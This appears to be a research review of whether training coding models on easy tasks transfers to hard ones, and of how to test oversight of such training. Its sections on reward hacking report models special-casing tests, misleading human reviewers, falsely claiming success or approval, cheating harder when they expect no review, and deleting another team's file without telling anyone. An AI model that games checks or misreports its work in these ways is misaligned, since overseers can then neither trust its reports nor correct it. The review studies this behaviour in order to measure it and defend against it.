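In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) built tasks that follow identical rules and differ only in how many actions they require. Long tasks made reinforcement learning unstable, because the agent rarely reached a reward and it was hard to determine which actions had led to it. Models trained with shortened tasks did better on the long versions. *h1* (2025) reports a similar result in mathematics, where training on chains of sixth-grade problems multiplied accuracy on harder tests by up to 2.06.

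*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) reports a much less hopeful result. A model with 1.7 billion parameters learned four-stage tasks perfectly but completed only 25% of eight-stage tasks and no sixteen-stage tasks. When the researchers supplied correct earlier steps, the model's accuracy on steps after the fourth was 68.8% in the eight-stage tasks and 50.4% in the sixteen-stage tasks. At 68.8% accuracy per step, it would get all four later steps right about 22% of the time, close to the 25% observed. The later steps were therefore harder for the model even when the earlier ones were correct. Training on full-length tasks improved the results.

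*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), which studies agents that work through a command line, offers a likely reason. Agents trained on short stretches of work tended to give up early, because the short stretches seldom showed how to recover from a mistake or change strategy. Agents trained on very long stretches kept going when they should have stopped. The best recipe was to train on all the short data and then half of the long data, which was more reliable than training on all the long data.

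| Training tasks | Test tasks | Result | Trained directly on the hard tasks | Hard supervision in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid-Gym's four tasks, 32B model | SWE-bench Verified | 7.0% → 32.4% | 20.6% to 40.2% | Some: locations of real fixes, and a strong model's plans |
| Function localisation only, 7B model | SWE-bench Verified | 1.8% → 12.8% | 10.6% | No issues or fixes, but a strong model to copy |
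| Contest problems in a dummy repository | 50 easier SWE-bench problems | Little transfer | Not tested on this subset | No |
| Kimi-Dev's fixed workflow, then agent recordings | SWE-bench Verified | 48.6% | The original model needed 5,016 recordings to reach what Kimi-Dev reached with 100 | Yes: real issues, fixes and tests |
| Four-stage tasks | Eight and sixteen stages | 25% and 0% | Better | No |
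| Short command-line work, then half the long data | Command-line tasks | More reliable than all the long data | The comparison in the previous column | Yes: the long data |

The rows with the strongest results all involve either some supervision on the hard task or a teacher that had mastered it. The two rows with neither show little transfer or transfer that fades quickly.

### Why developers train on repositories anyway

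SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym take the direct approach by supplying repositories in which an agent can run the code, attempt an issue and find out from tests whether it succeeded. SWE-Gym collected real issues, while R2E-Gym generates its tasks by pairing tests with issue descriptions written by software (Jain, 2026, *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents*). This produced far more training data, and a model fine-tuned on it scored 13.8 points higher than a model of the same size fine-tuned on SWE-Gym. DeepSWE, an agent trained by reinforcement learning with the tests as its only reward, reached 42.2%, higher than any of the fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter models in the earlier table.

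The popularity of this approach suggests that few developers trust simple tasks to be enough when they can get hard ones, but it doesn't show that simple tasks fail. Open-source projects provide thousands of fixes with tests attached, so these developers don't have to rely on generalisation from simple tasks. Narrow tasks are attractive mainly because they are cheap. A Hybrid-Gym example costs 0.07 cents to prepare, compared with 2.32 cents for SWE-smith, largely because nobody has to get a whole repository running first.

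In practice, developers use narrow tasks as preparation or as a supplement. Kimi-Dev still needed agent recordings at the end. Xie and colleagues got their best results for writing tests and building libraries by combining their tasks with SWE-Play, a collection that covers several kinds of repository work. The test-writing score rose from 16.2% with SWE-Play alone to 21.0% with both.

Direct training on one kind of hard task also doesn't guarantee general skill with repositories. Training on either SWE-Gym or R2E-Gym made the 32-billion-parameter model much worse at writing tests than it was without that training.

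### Many easy steps or parts that interact

A developer might still hope that a large change is only a long list of small ones, and that agents fail at it only because errors accumulate. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, turn this view into a prediction. Start the agent at each stage with all the earlier stages done correctly, measure its success rate there, and multiply:

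expected success = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

horizon residual = log(expected success ÷ observed success)

An agent that makes each of four repairs 80% of the time should complete all four 41% of the time. If it completes all four only 10% of the time, the residual is log(0.41/0.10), or about 1.41, which the number of steps doesn't explain. Harder later stages don't explain it either, because measuring each stage separately already accounts for their difficulty. The remaining explanation is that the agent's own earlier work, or its long record of that work, interferes with its later repairs.

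The number of steps in a task is also a poor guide to how much those steps interact. Peng and colleagues contrast a hundred independent renamings with a change to how a program stores its data, which forces changes in every layer above. The second job may have fewer steps, but each step depends on the one before.

*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) provides the best data for testing this. It uses 100 chains of real bugs, nearly all three bugs long, and the fixes within each chain touch the same files, functions or classes. Seven models attempted each chain in two ways. In one, a correct human fix replaced each of the model's attempts before the model started on the next bug. In the other, the model had to build on its own fixes. The table gives the results for GPT-5.5.

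| | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct earlier fixes supplied | 61.2% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| Agent's own earlier fixes | 62.5% | 40.5% | 28.2% |

Across all models, the success rate per bug fell from 58.9% to 36.5% when agents had to continue from their own earlier work, even though the later bugs were no harder. Giving agents a record of what they had done earlier barely helped, raising the average to 36.9%.

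The results for whole chains complicate this apparent support for the interaction view. Agents fixed every bug in 20.0% of chains when they were given correct earlier fixes, and in 17.0% when they weren't. With the first figure as the expected success rate, the residual is only 0.16. Agents that made no mistakes seem to have lost little by building on their own work. Most of the losses were in chains where an earlier fix had failed or was incomplete, and one mistake there tended to make later fixes fail too. GPT-5.5 fixed 28% of third bugs and completely fixed about 23% of chains, so it rarely fixed a third bug after an earlier failure.

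The "many easy steps" view is therefore roughly right about the chance of a perfect result in these short chains, but it underestimates the damage an error can do. A missed step in a codebase can break work that would otherwise have been correct, whereas a missed step in a list of independent tasks leaves only that task undone. Early review is more valuable than this view implies, because catching the first bad fix also protects the ones after it.

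The agents' typical mistake was to change too little. When Jin and colleagues could trace a later failure to one shared file, agents had left out a necessary edit about nine times as often as they had made an unnecessary one. In one chain, the human fix changed five files, but the agent changed only the two that the issue named. The agent's fix for a later bug then failed its test, even though the agent had edited the right file correctly. It may be unfair to blame the agent for some of these failures, because an issue doesn't always mention the wider changes that the human made. Jin and colleagues also chose bugs that overlap, so earlier fixes would probably interfere less with later ones in ordinary maintenance.

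Performance drops more over longer sequences of tasks. Deng, Chen and colleagues gave agents 98 development tasks in seven repositories, many of which depended on earlier tasks. On a score that covers both adding new features and preserving old ones, models got over 80% when they did each task separately and at most 38% when they worked continuously. They kept adding features at a steady rate, but faults in existing code accumulated faster than they could repair them. Peng and colleagues point out that nobody has multiplied the separate scores to get an expected score for continuous work, so part of the drop may come from the number of steps alone.

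If most of the harm comes from edits that an agent leaves out, developers could use another narrow task to train agents to avoid these omissions. In Hybrid-Gym's dependency search, an agent finds the functions that a given function calls. To avoid the late-fee error, an agent would instead need to find which parts of the system rely on the date function and what each part needs from it. Software can list many of the callers, so that part of the task needs no human labels. Someone who knows the customers would still have to say which callers need the day first.

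## How the transfer can fail without anyone noticing

Most experiments on transfer count a hard program as correct when it passes its tests. But a model trained on simple code might write good programs only where people can check them, and its pass rate would be the same as if it wrote good programs everywhere.

### Two rules that agree on easy programs

Suppose a developer trains a code generator by rewarding date functions that pass twelve tests and a reviewer's inspection. The generator could learn to do what the user wants or to produce whatever passes the check. For a date function, both lead to the same program. A function that stored the twelve expected answers and returned nonsense for every other date would pass the tests, but the reviewer would see the stored answers in fifteen lines of code and reject it.

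The late-fee change might come with tests for 40 invoices. A program that special-cases those 40 could charge the expected fee on each and still misread the date on other British invoices. A reviewer could easily miss the special case among forty files of code.

| Rule the generator learned | Date function | Late-fee change |
|---|---|---|
| Do what the user wants | Works on every date and passes | Charges the right fee on every invoice and passes |
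| Do whatever passes the check | Works on every date and passes | May charge the right fee only on the 40 test invoices, and passes |

More easy examples don't help. If we treat training as weighing evidence for the two rules, each example changes the odds like this:

new odds = old odds × P(rewarded output | user's intent) ÷ P(rewarded output | passing the check)

A network could learn to write correct code or to write code that passes the checks. When both rules produce the same program, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, so training on a thousand such date functions doesn't change the odds. When they differ, training rewards the code that passes. If the tests and the reviewer both miss a fault on 29 February, training therefore favours the second rule. A network doesn't literally do this calculation, and pretraining may have given it a strong leaning towards one rule, but the developer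 can't tell which one from its results on easy programs.

Hidden tests can expose the special-cased program. For example, a generator may get all 40 visible invoices right but half of 40 new ones wrong. But an honest mistake can produce the same pattern, so someone still has to read the failing program to learn what happened. In *EvilGenie*, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared ways of catching agents that cheat on contest problems. A language model judge was highly effective in clear cases, and hidden tests improved detection only minimally. Contest programs are short, though, and a judge may have more trouble with a program of forty files.

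### Finding out which rule a model learned

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in which a game-playing agent behaved correctly while following the wrong rule. Researchers rewarded the agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right instead of looking for the coin.

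The team, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, separated the two rules in language models by changing what a model believed about its grader, the process that scores its work. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded a certain coding style and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed this. The measure was

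grader gap = share of programs in the style when the grader rewards it − share when the grader rewards its opposite

If the first copy uses the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed its developer would have a negative gap.

The team applied this to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included reinforcement learning but no safety training. The gap tended to grow during training, while the models' preferences among other authorities changed much less. The same happened with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then needed that tool to finish the task. At the late checkpoint, whether the model kept its promise depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded, far more than at the early checkpoint.

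These checkpoints came from an older model, and OpenAI would not have released them in that state. Still, the experiment shows that reinforcement learning can strengthen the wrong rule. It also shows why good behaviour under observation is weak evidence that a model has learned the right rule, since a model that follows its grader will behave well whenever it predicts that the grader will reward good behaviour.

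### Why hard tasks invite cheating

Reinforcement learning can strongly reinforce cheating on hard problems. GRPO reinforces a passing program most when the rest of its group fails, even if that program passes only by special-casing the tests. *Kevin* (2025) reports this problem from training models to write fast code for graphics chips. Smaller models often copied the reference program they were supposed to improve, probably because nothing else they wrote earned a reward. A more capable model did better, but it still sometimes rewrote only the trivial parts of a calculation.

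One argument for training on easy programs is that honest attempts usually succeed and cheating gains little. But the model will eventually be given harder tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gave five models three puzzle games with built-in ways to cheat and raised the difficulty in five steps. For most models and games, cheating increased without any further training at every step.

Coding agents show a similar tendency. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) ran eight models three times on each of twenty tasks and found cheating attempts on all but two. More of the models tended to try cheating when a task was at the edge of what the models could solve.

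Models also take shortcuts when they don't need to. Cursor, a company that sells a coding tool, audited Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro and found that in 63% of its successes the model had looked up the existing fix instead of working it out. When Cursor blocked access to the project's history and most of the internet, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. That drop is much smaller than the share of looked-up fixes, so the model could probably have solved most of those problems itself. Looking up a fix is sensible in ordinary work, but here it made the score a poor guide to how the model would do on private code. The patches were correct and would have passed hidden tests too, so only the audit of the model's actions revealed the lookups.

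### Programs that look right to a reviewer

When people judge a model's answers, the model can learn to satisfy them without being right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using a 7-billion-parameter model that wrote solutions to APPS problems. In a pilot study, human judges usually wrote two or three simple tests for each program, so the team rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, as a stand-in for human approval.

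The judges were ten computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. The researchers knew which programs were correct from the full test suites, which averaged 34 tests per problem.

After the model's training, the judges' approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points, but the share of correct programs barely changed. The judges' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, they accepted 29.6% of the earlier programs and 47.9% of the later ones. They spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless.

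The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the judges relied more on testing. Those programs often passed every test a judge wrote, while the earlier model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full test suite, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program, but the judge's own tests caught only the earlier model's program.

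A developer who tracked only approval would have seen steady improvement. The warning sign is a growing gap between approval and correctness, and seeing it requires a slower, better check on at least some programs. Sandwiching experiments, in which experts grade work that non-experts supervised, include such a check by design. A detector that uses a model's internal activity was not a substitute for this check. It had been almost perfect at spotting flaws that researchers had trained another model to insert, but it did little better than guessing on these programs. Rewarding the model for passing all the tests improved correctness, and the model's remaining errors then misled the judges far less often.

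This result comes from an older, small model, and the experiment has serious critics. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training software cut off roughly a third of the programming problems, so the model didn't see them in full. It also limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. On the study's other task, answering questions about stories, the model saw only a fraction of each story and the reward model saw none of it. After the critics fixed these faults and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the misleading effect on the reward model disappeared.

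Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun the programming experiment or the human study. If the run that rewarded all the tests had the same limits, the cut-off problems can't fully explain the programming result, because correctness improved in that run. But the size of the effect is doubtful, and nobody seems to have repeated the study with current models and professional reviewers. The closest later measurement is outside programming. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that training on human feedback made evaluators more satisfied with a shopping assistant, while its misleading statements also became more common.

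### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

Bad work can pass tests even when nobody cheats. For METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without being told who wrote them. They decided whether they would merge each patch, meaning add it to the project.

Maintainers are strict and not fully consistent, so METR also showed them 47 human patches that the projects had accepted in the past. They approved 68% of these, and METR measured the agents against that rate:

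adjusted merge rate = share of AI patches approved ÷ 0.68

If an agent's patches pass the tests on 60% of issues and maintainers would merge 24.5%, the adjusted rate is 36%. The adjusted rate averaged about 24 percentage points below the test score. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

Some rejected patches were merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the reported problem. Those two failures matter most for the late-fee change. The mix of failures varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its patches passed the tests without fixing the problem.

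The agents got only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a patch after review. METR also thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the rejection rate may be lower now. Reviewing a sample of passing patches is still a useful way for a developer to find faults that the tests miss.

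### How often current agents cheat

The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives recent figures for many models, showing the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) says that cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store, deleted a file that another team was using and finished without reporting it. The table also includes figures from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

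| Model | Runs with cheating, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

A model's cheating rate depends heavily on the tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 has a rate of 11% on CheatBench, a benchmark from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*. That is the lowest of any model. The next lowest is at 39%, and Grok is at 78%. Zvi's review found signs of reward hacking in GPT-6.2 Astra, the model with the lowest rate from Gray Swan. Neither CheatBench's nor Gray Swan's published averages separate easy tasks from hard ones, so a developer can't use them to predict how an agent will behave on a large codebase.

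How a model is trained seems to strongly affect how often it cheats. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on multi-step tasks and found cheating rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with sharp differences between styles of training. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes Thaman's finding that in 72% of the cheating episodes, the model's written reasoning explicitly justified the cheating. Someone who reads the reasoning can therefore catch many cases, but not those where it gives no sign of cheating.

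Real work contains fewer deliberate temptations than a benchmark. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. In some cases, an agent falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved its work.

Failures this rare are easy to miss in a small sample. If 2% of sessions contain a failure, an expert who recognises every failure has a 64% chance of seeing at least one in 50 sessions, and needs to examine about 149 sessions for a 95% chance. An expert who missed 48% of failures, about the rate at which Wen's judges accepted wrong programs after training, would need about 286. A model could screen the sessions first, but it would raise false alarms like those from the linter-trained model.

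### Whether cheating on simple tasks spreads

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports a warning that cheating on small tasks is a sign of worse to come. The best experiment on this in code is *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which gave small models arithmetic puzzles from the game Countdown and a file containing the test. A model could solve the puzzle or alter the files so that the test passed. The reward depended only on the test, but the researchers could calculate whether the answer was right.

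Two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The team then fine-tuned the other models on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping every solution that passed its test. About 1.2% of these were cheats, which o4-mini had produced when it couldn't find an honest answer. After this fine-tuning, several more models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, and one cheated on 96% of puzzles.

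The habit of cheating carried over to writing programs. The researchers showed the models up to three tests for each HumanEval problem and kept the rest hidden. Among programs that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 4% to 41% for one model and from 3% to 38% for another. The second model cheated on 14% of harder problems from LeetCode. The models had learned to interfere with the test, but on HumanEval they wrote the answers to the visible tests into their programs. They had apparently learned to exploit checks in general, beyond the trick that training had rewarded.

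Other studies find that learning to cheat leads models to more serious misconduct. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* reports that training on minor cheating made models more likely to cheat in ways that required serious harm and evading oversight. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to deceive and sabotage. Ordinary training on human feedback then corrected its behaviour in chat but not in programming, so anyone who supervises only simple interactions could miss such misconduct.

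### Whether honesty carries over too

If a tendency to cheat can spread from simple tasks, a tendency to be honest might spread as well. Reporting a missing due date is the same act in a fifteen-line program as in a forty-file codebase, and it requires much less skill than changing the late-fee code. The model also seems to have the knowledge it needs. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) found that models which cheated could tell that users didn't want them to, and disavowed cheating when asked. That supports Burns and colleagues' argument that supervision only has to draw out what a strong model already knows, but these models cheated despite having that knowledge.

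The best direct evidence for honesty also comes from *Countdown-Code*. Khalifa and colleagues reduced the reward whenever a model cheated on the arithmetic puzzles, which they could detect by checking whether it had altered the files. With the largest penalty, cheating fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on the LeetCode problems, although the penalty never applied to either. The correction transferred from a simple task to harder ones, but incompletely, since the model had cheated on only 3% of HumanEval problems before any of this training.

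Removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning worked better on the puzzles themselves. Cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved more puzzles honestly than under any other treatment. This kind of filtering is practical for a developer who trains on short programs, which is an advantage of easy data.

There is some evidence that newer models misbehave less. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as an earlier model, Sol. *Coding or Cheating?* concludes that recent Claude models no longer show the cheating that users had reported in earlier ones. It bases this on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that Cursor caught looking up fixes, so the conclusion may hold only for some kinds of shortcut. Developers also train these models on far more than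 simple programs, so the models' better behaviour may come from supervision on hard tasks.

A model may also lose its honesty when later training rewards cheating. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained a small open model to have a good character and then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. The character training did not prevent the model from cheating on new tasks, including repository tasks that it could pass only by cheating. The experiment rewarded cheating directly, so it doesn't rule out that honesty would carry over from training with sound checks.

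OpenAI warns that Astra's results are also limited because models can sometimes recognise an evaluation. A model that had learned to be honest and one that had learned to satisfy its grader could both receive few flags in a simulation they recognised. They would handle the late-fee change differently only when they believed that nobody would check.

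## What evidence would show that oversight scales

A model that behaves well only where people check it will look fine to anyone using the same checks. An experiment on transfer therefore needs a second group, who can judge complex code reliably and took no part in the training. Researchers call this design sandwiching. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021, and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes it in detail and reports a simplified version of the experiment.

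The model is better at the task than a group of non-experts but less reliable than a group of experts. The non-experts supervise it by any method they like, but without help from experts, including anything experts have already written. Once the non-experts are satisfied, the experts score the result and compare it with that of a model that experts supervised. The non-experts are in the position of a developer whose codebase is too large to read, except that the experts will tell them afterwards what they missed.

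### What the first experiment found

Bowman and colleagues used two sets of multiple-choice questions, one from specialised exams and one about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Participants had only five minutes to consult a story, so even capable readers were non-experts on it. They could also question a chatbot with 52 billion parameters that often made mistakes.

| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
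|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People using the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using an unreliable model did better than either the people or the model alone, but they were overconfident. When participants' combined vote on an exam question reached 99% confidence, it was right 81% of the time. A developer who relied on that confidence to decide when supervision was good enough would have stopped too early.

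The experiment departed from the full design in several ways. Participants saw the right answer after each question, whereas a real supervisor of difficult work never does. The team also dropped one of the five participants in each group for doing too well without help. Most importantly for easy-to-hard transfer, nobody trained the model on the participants' judgements.

### A sandwich for code

A time limit works for code too. Ordinary reviewers could spend ten minutes on each short function, and experts could spend hours on each large change, using a list of its known faults. The experimenters would start from a codebase they had audited thoroughly, plant faults in it, and record each one before any model or reviewer saw the code.

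A reviewer's score depends on which faults experimenters plant. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes tests in which AI reviewers looked for one planted bug in each of five Python functions. Claude found every textbook bug, such as a wrong rule for leap years, on every run. For bugs that required knowledge of a particular business, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the model. Five functions is a small sample, but the contrast suggests that experimenters should plant faults like the misread British date, because almost any reviewer would look reliable on a test full of textbook bugs.

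Planted bugs may also look artificial. McAleese and colleagues checked for this by training models to tell altered code from unaltered code, and small models struggled. But the planted bugs were still unlike ChatGPT's own errors, so a fair test should also include some natural errors.

Experimenters can test an evaluator by planting faults, and a generator by setting traps in the requests it receives. For example, a request to change late fees might not mention that British customers write the day before the month in dates, although other files in the codebase make this clear. The experts know about the trap, but the reviewers who supervise the training don't.

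### Keeping the hard answers out

The first thing to check in any claim of transfer is whether labels from hard tasks influenced the model. They can do so even when the training set contains no hard examples. In mathematics, Sun and colleagues trained only on answers to easy problems, but they chose when to stop reinforcement learning by measuring accuracy on 500 validation problems from all five levels of difficulty, about half of which were hard.

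The validation problems were separate from the test problems, so lucky guesses on the test don't inflate the final score. But a developer who had answers only to the easy problems could not have chosen the stopping point in the same way. Judging by easy problems alone can also mean keeping a model that is worse on hard ones. In one run, Sun and colleagues used preference optimisation on questions of every level, with an evaluator trained on easy problems scoring the hard ones. Accuracy on easy problems rose from 44.1% to 49.6%, while accuracy on hard problems fell from 14.9% to 10.7%.

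The team could easily fix this leak by choosing the stopping points again using only easy validation problems and reporting both results. The leak affects only the reinforcement-learning runs, not the study's coding results, which came from best-of-n selection. Experimenters can also leak hard labels by using them to choose a prompt, a learning rate or which of several methods to report. The safest arrangement is for someone outside the team to hold the hard answers and score the final models once.

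The second check is whether the model saw the test problems in pretraining. If it memorised their solutions, training on easy problems may only prompt it to recall them, which would look the same as transfer. Sun's coding results may have this problem, because APPS was released in 2021, two years before Code Llama. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified partly for the same reason. Testing on a private codebase, or on tasks written after the model's training data ends, removes most of the risk.

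### Comparisons, forecasts and separate scores

Showing transfer also requires comparing the model with a copy that was trained well on hard tasks. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 34 billion parameters on two collections of worked solutions. With the better collection, the model scored 35.4% after training on all levels and 32.2% after training on easy ones. With the poorer collection, the scores were 25.6% and 24.8%. The team suspects that poor solutions teach little beyond the format of an answer. If so, hard examples would add little, and the smaller gap with the poorer collection would not be evidence of better transfer.

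Testing at several levels of difficulty shows whether the benefit of training on simple programs shrinks as programs get harder, and how fast. The experimenters should publish a forecast for the hardest level before anyone scores it, because an explanation written afterwards can be made to fit almost any result. Anyone who wants to rely on the model beyond the hardest test also needs to know how accurate such forecasts are.

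The last check is to score correctness separately from following the user's intent, because one can carry over without the other. The experts can also give their main reason for each rejection, as METR's maintainers did. Those maintainers also reviewed some patches that had failed the automatic tests, and the tests had rejected a valid fix for one issue in 27.

Zhou and colleagues separated intent from code more completely. They used sandwiching to test their system of small decisions, but mainly scored the requirements document instead of the finished website. A document is much easier to assess, and a bad website may come from either a misunderstood request or a bug. A study of code also has to score the finished program.

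### How many hard problems are enough

Even a clean experiment may have too few hard problems to settle anything. On competition problems in code, Sun's 34-billion-parameter generator solved 0 out of 100 with one sample and 3 with the evaluator's choice from 16. If the evaluator had made no difference, each of those three problems would have been as likely to favour one method as the other. The chance of all three going the same way is

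p = 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25

Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05, which requires at least six gains if there are no losses. If the true gain is 3 problems in 100, a test needs about 260 problems to have an 80% chance of showing six gains.

The rise from 10 to 32 solved interview problems out of 300 is far firmer. The published totals don't show whether the 32 include the original 10, but even if they include none, 32 gains against 10 losses give a p-value of about 0.001. The comparison with greedy decoding, which solved 18, is less secure because its p-value could be anywhere from 0.0001, if the evaluator's choices also solved all 18, to 0.065, if they solved none of the 18.

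The reinforcement-learning result on hard mathematics problems is weaker than it looks from the percentages. Judging from the published scores, the test had about 262 hard problems, so the rise from 12.2% to 14.9% is a rise from 32 solved problems to 39. The p-value could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.48, depending on how much the two sets of solved problems overlap.

### A complete experiment

Suppose a developer wants to know whether training a model on ten-minute judgements of short functions improves its work on changes like the late-fee one. The experimenters use a private billing system with several hundred files and write 200 test tasks at each of four levels. The pass rates below are invented to illustrate the analysis.

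| Level | Task | Expert time per attempt | Untrained copy | Easy-trained copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One function | 6 minutes | 80% | 91% |
| 2 | Several functions in one file | 30 minutes | 60% | 76% |
| 3 | A change to three to five files | 1 hour | 45% | 60% |
| 4 | A change to 20 or more files | 2 hours | 30% | Forecast: 40% |

Ten ordinary reviewers compare 400 pairs of short functions, which takes about 67 hours. Preference optimisation on their choices produces the easy-trained copy. Four experts compare 400 pairs of level-4 changes to produce the hard-trained copy, which takes 800 hours at two hours a pair. Twelve other experts then score all three copies' attempts without knowing which copy wrote them. This takes 2,160 hours, and second opinions on a fifth of the level-4 attempts bring the scoring time to 2,400 hours, or five weeks' work for each of the twelve.

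Training results vary by chance, so the experimenters should train three easy-trained copies and give each a third of the tasks. This averages out some of that variation without adding to the experts' work.

To make the forecast, the experimenters measure the gain at each level on the scale of the Rasch model:

gain = log(easy-trained passes ÷ failures) − log(untrained passes ÷ failures)

The gains at the first three levels are 0.93, 0.75 and 0.61. A straight line fitted to them predicts a gain of 0.44 at level 4, so the trained copy would pass 40% of tasks if the untrained copy passes 30%. This forecast is imprecise because extending the line magnifies the errors in the three measured gains. If the copies mostly solve the same tasks, the 95% range for the observed score is about 27% to 55%. With 800 tasks at each of the first three levels, it would narrow to 31% to 50%.

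On 200 tasks, a rise from 30% to 40% might consist of 36 tasks that only the easy-trained copy solves and 16 that only the untrained copy solves, which would give a p-value of 0.008. If the true effect is this size, a 200-task test has roughly an 80% chance of producing a p-value below 0.05, but detecting a five-point gain would take more than 600 tasks. If the hard-trained copy scores 44%, the gap recovered is 10 of 14 points, or 71%, though 200 tasks are too few to tell 40% from 44%.

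Each level-4 task also contains a problem the model should report, such as a customer record with no due date. Some of the training functions contain a small version of the same problem, and the reviewers prefer programs that report it. Suppose the untrained copy reports half of the level-4 problems.

| Easy-trained copy, correct changes | Easy-trained copy, problems reported | Hard-trained copy, correct changes | Conclusion |
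|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 65% | 44% | Both the skill and the standard carried over |
| 40% | 50% | 44% | The skill carried over, but the standard did not |
| 31% | 65% | 44% | The standard carried over without the skill |
| 31% | 50% | 44% | Evidence against useful transfer |
| 31% | 50% | 31% | No verdict on skill, because hard training didn't help either |

For a random half of the tasks, the experimenters should also tell the model that nobody will review its change before it goes live. If it reports 80% of the problems when it expects a review and 50% when it doesn't, it has learned to satisfy reviewers. A small difference would be reassuring only if the model believed what it was told.

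### Beyond what experts can check

The experiment works because experts can score level 4. Level 5 might be a system so large that no team of experts could audit a change to it. Extending the line fitted to all four levels predicts a gain of 0.28 at level 5, with a 95% range from −0.14 to 0.70. Training on simple programs might therefore have no effect at level 5, or do some harm, even if the trend stays straight, and experts couldn't score level 5 to check whether it does.

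In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute make a general version of this objection. They discuss using AI agents to do safety research, much of which has no clear standard of correctness. Developers could train the agents on similar tasks that are easier to supervise, but they can't directly measure how well that training generalises to tasks whose results nobody can evaluate. They see two possible solutions, neither of which is available yet: a theory good enough to predict how training generalises, or better ways of evaluating the hard tasks themselves.

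There are reasons to expect a trend to break just where scores are no longer available. Training on human approval can remove the errors people notice and leave mainly those they miss. A model's behaviour can also change when it reaches the limit of its ability. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task in 29% of samples.

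More experiments can help less than one might expect, because they can all rest on the same assumption, such as that planted faults resemble natural ones. Suppose ten studies support transfer and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is one in ten billion. If they all depend on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, that chance is 10%.

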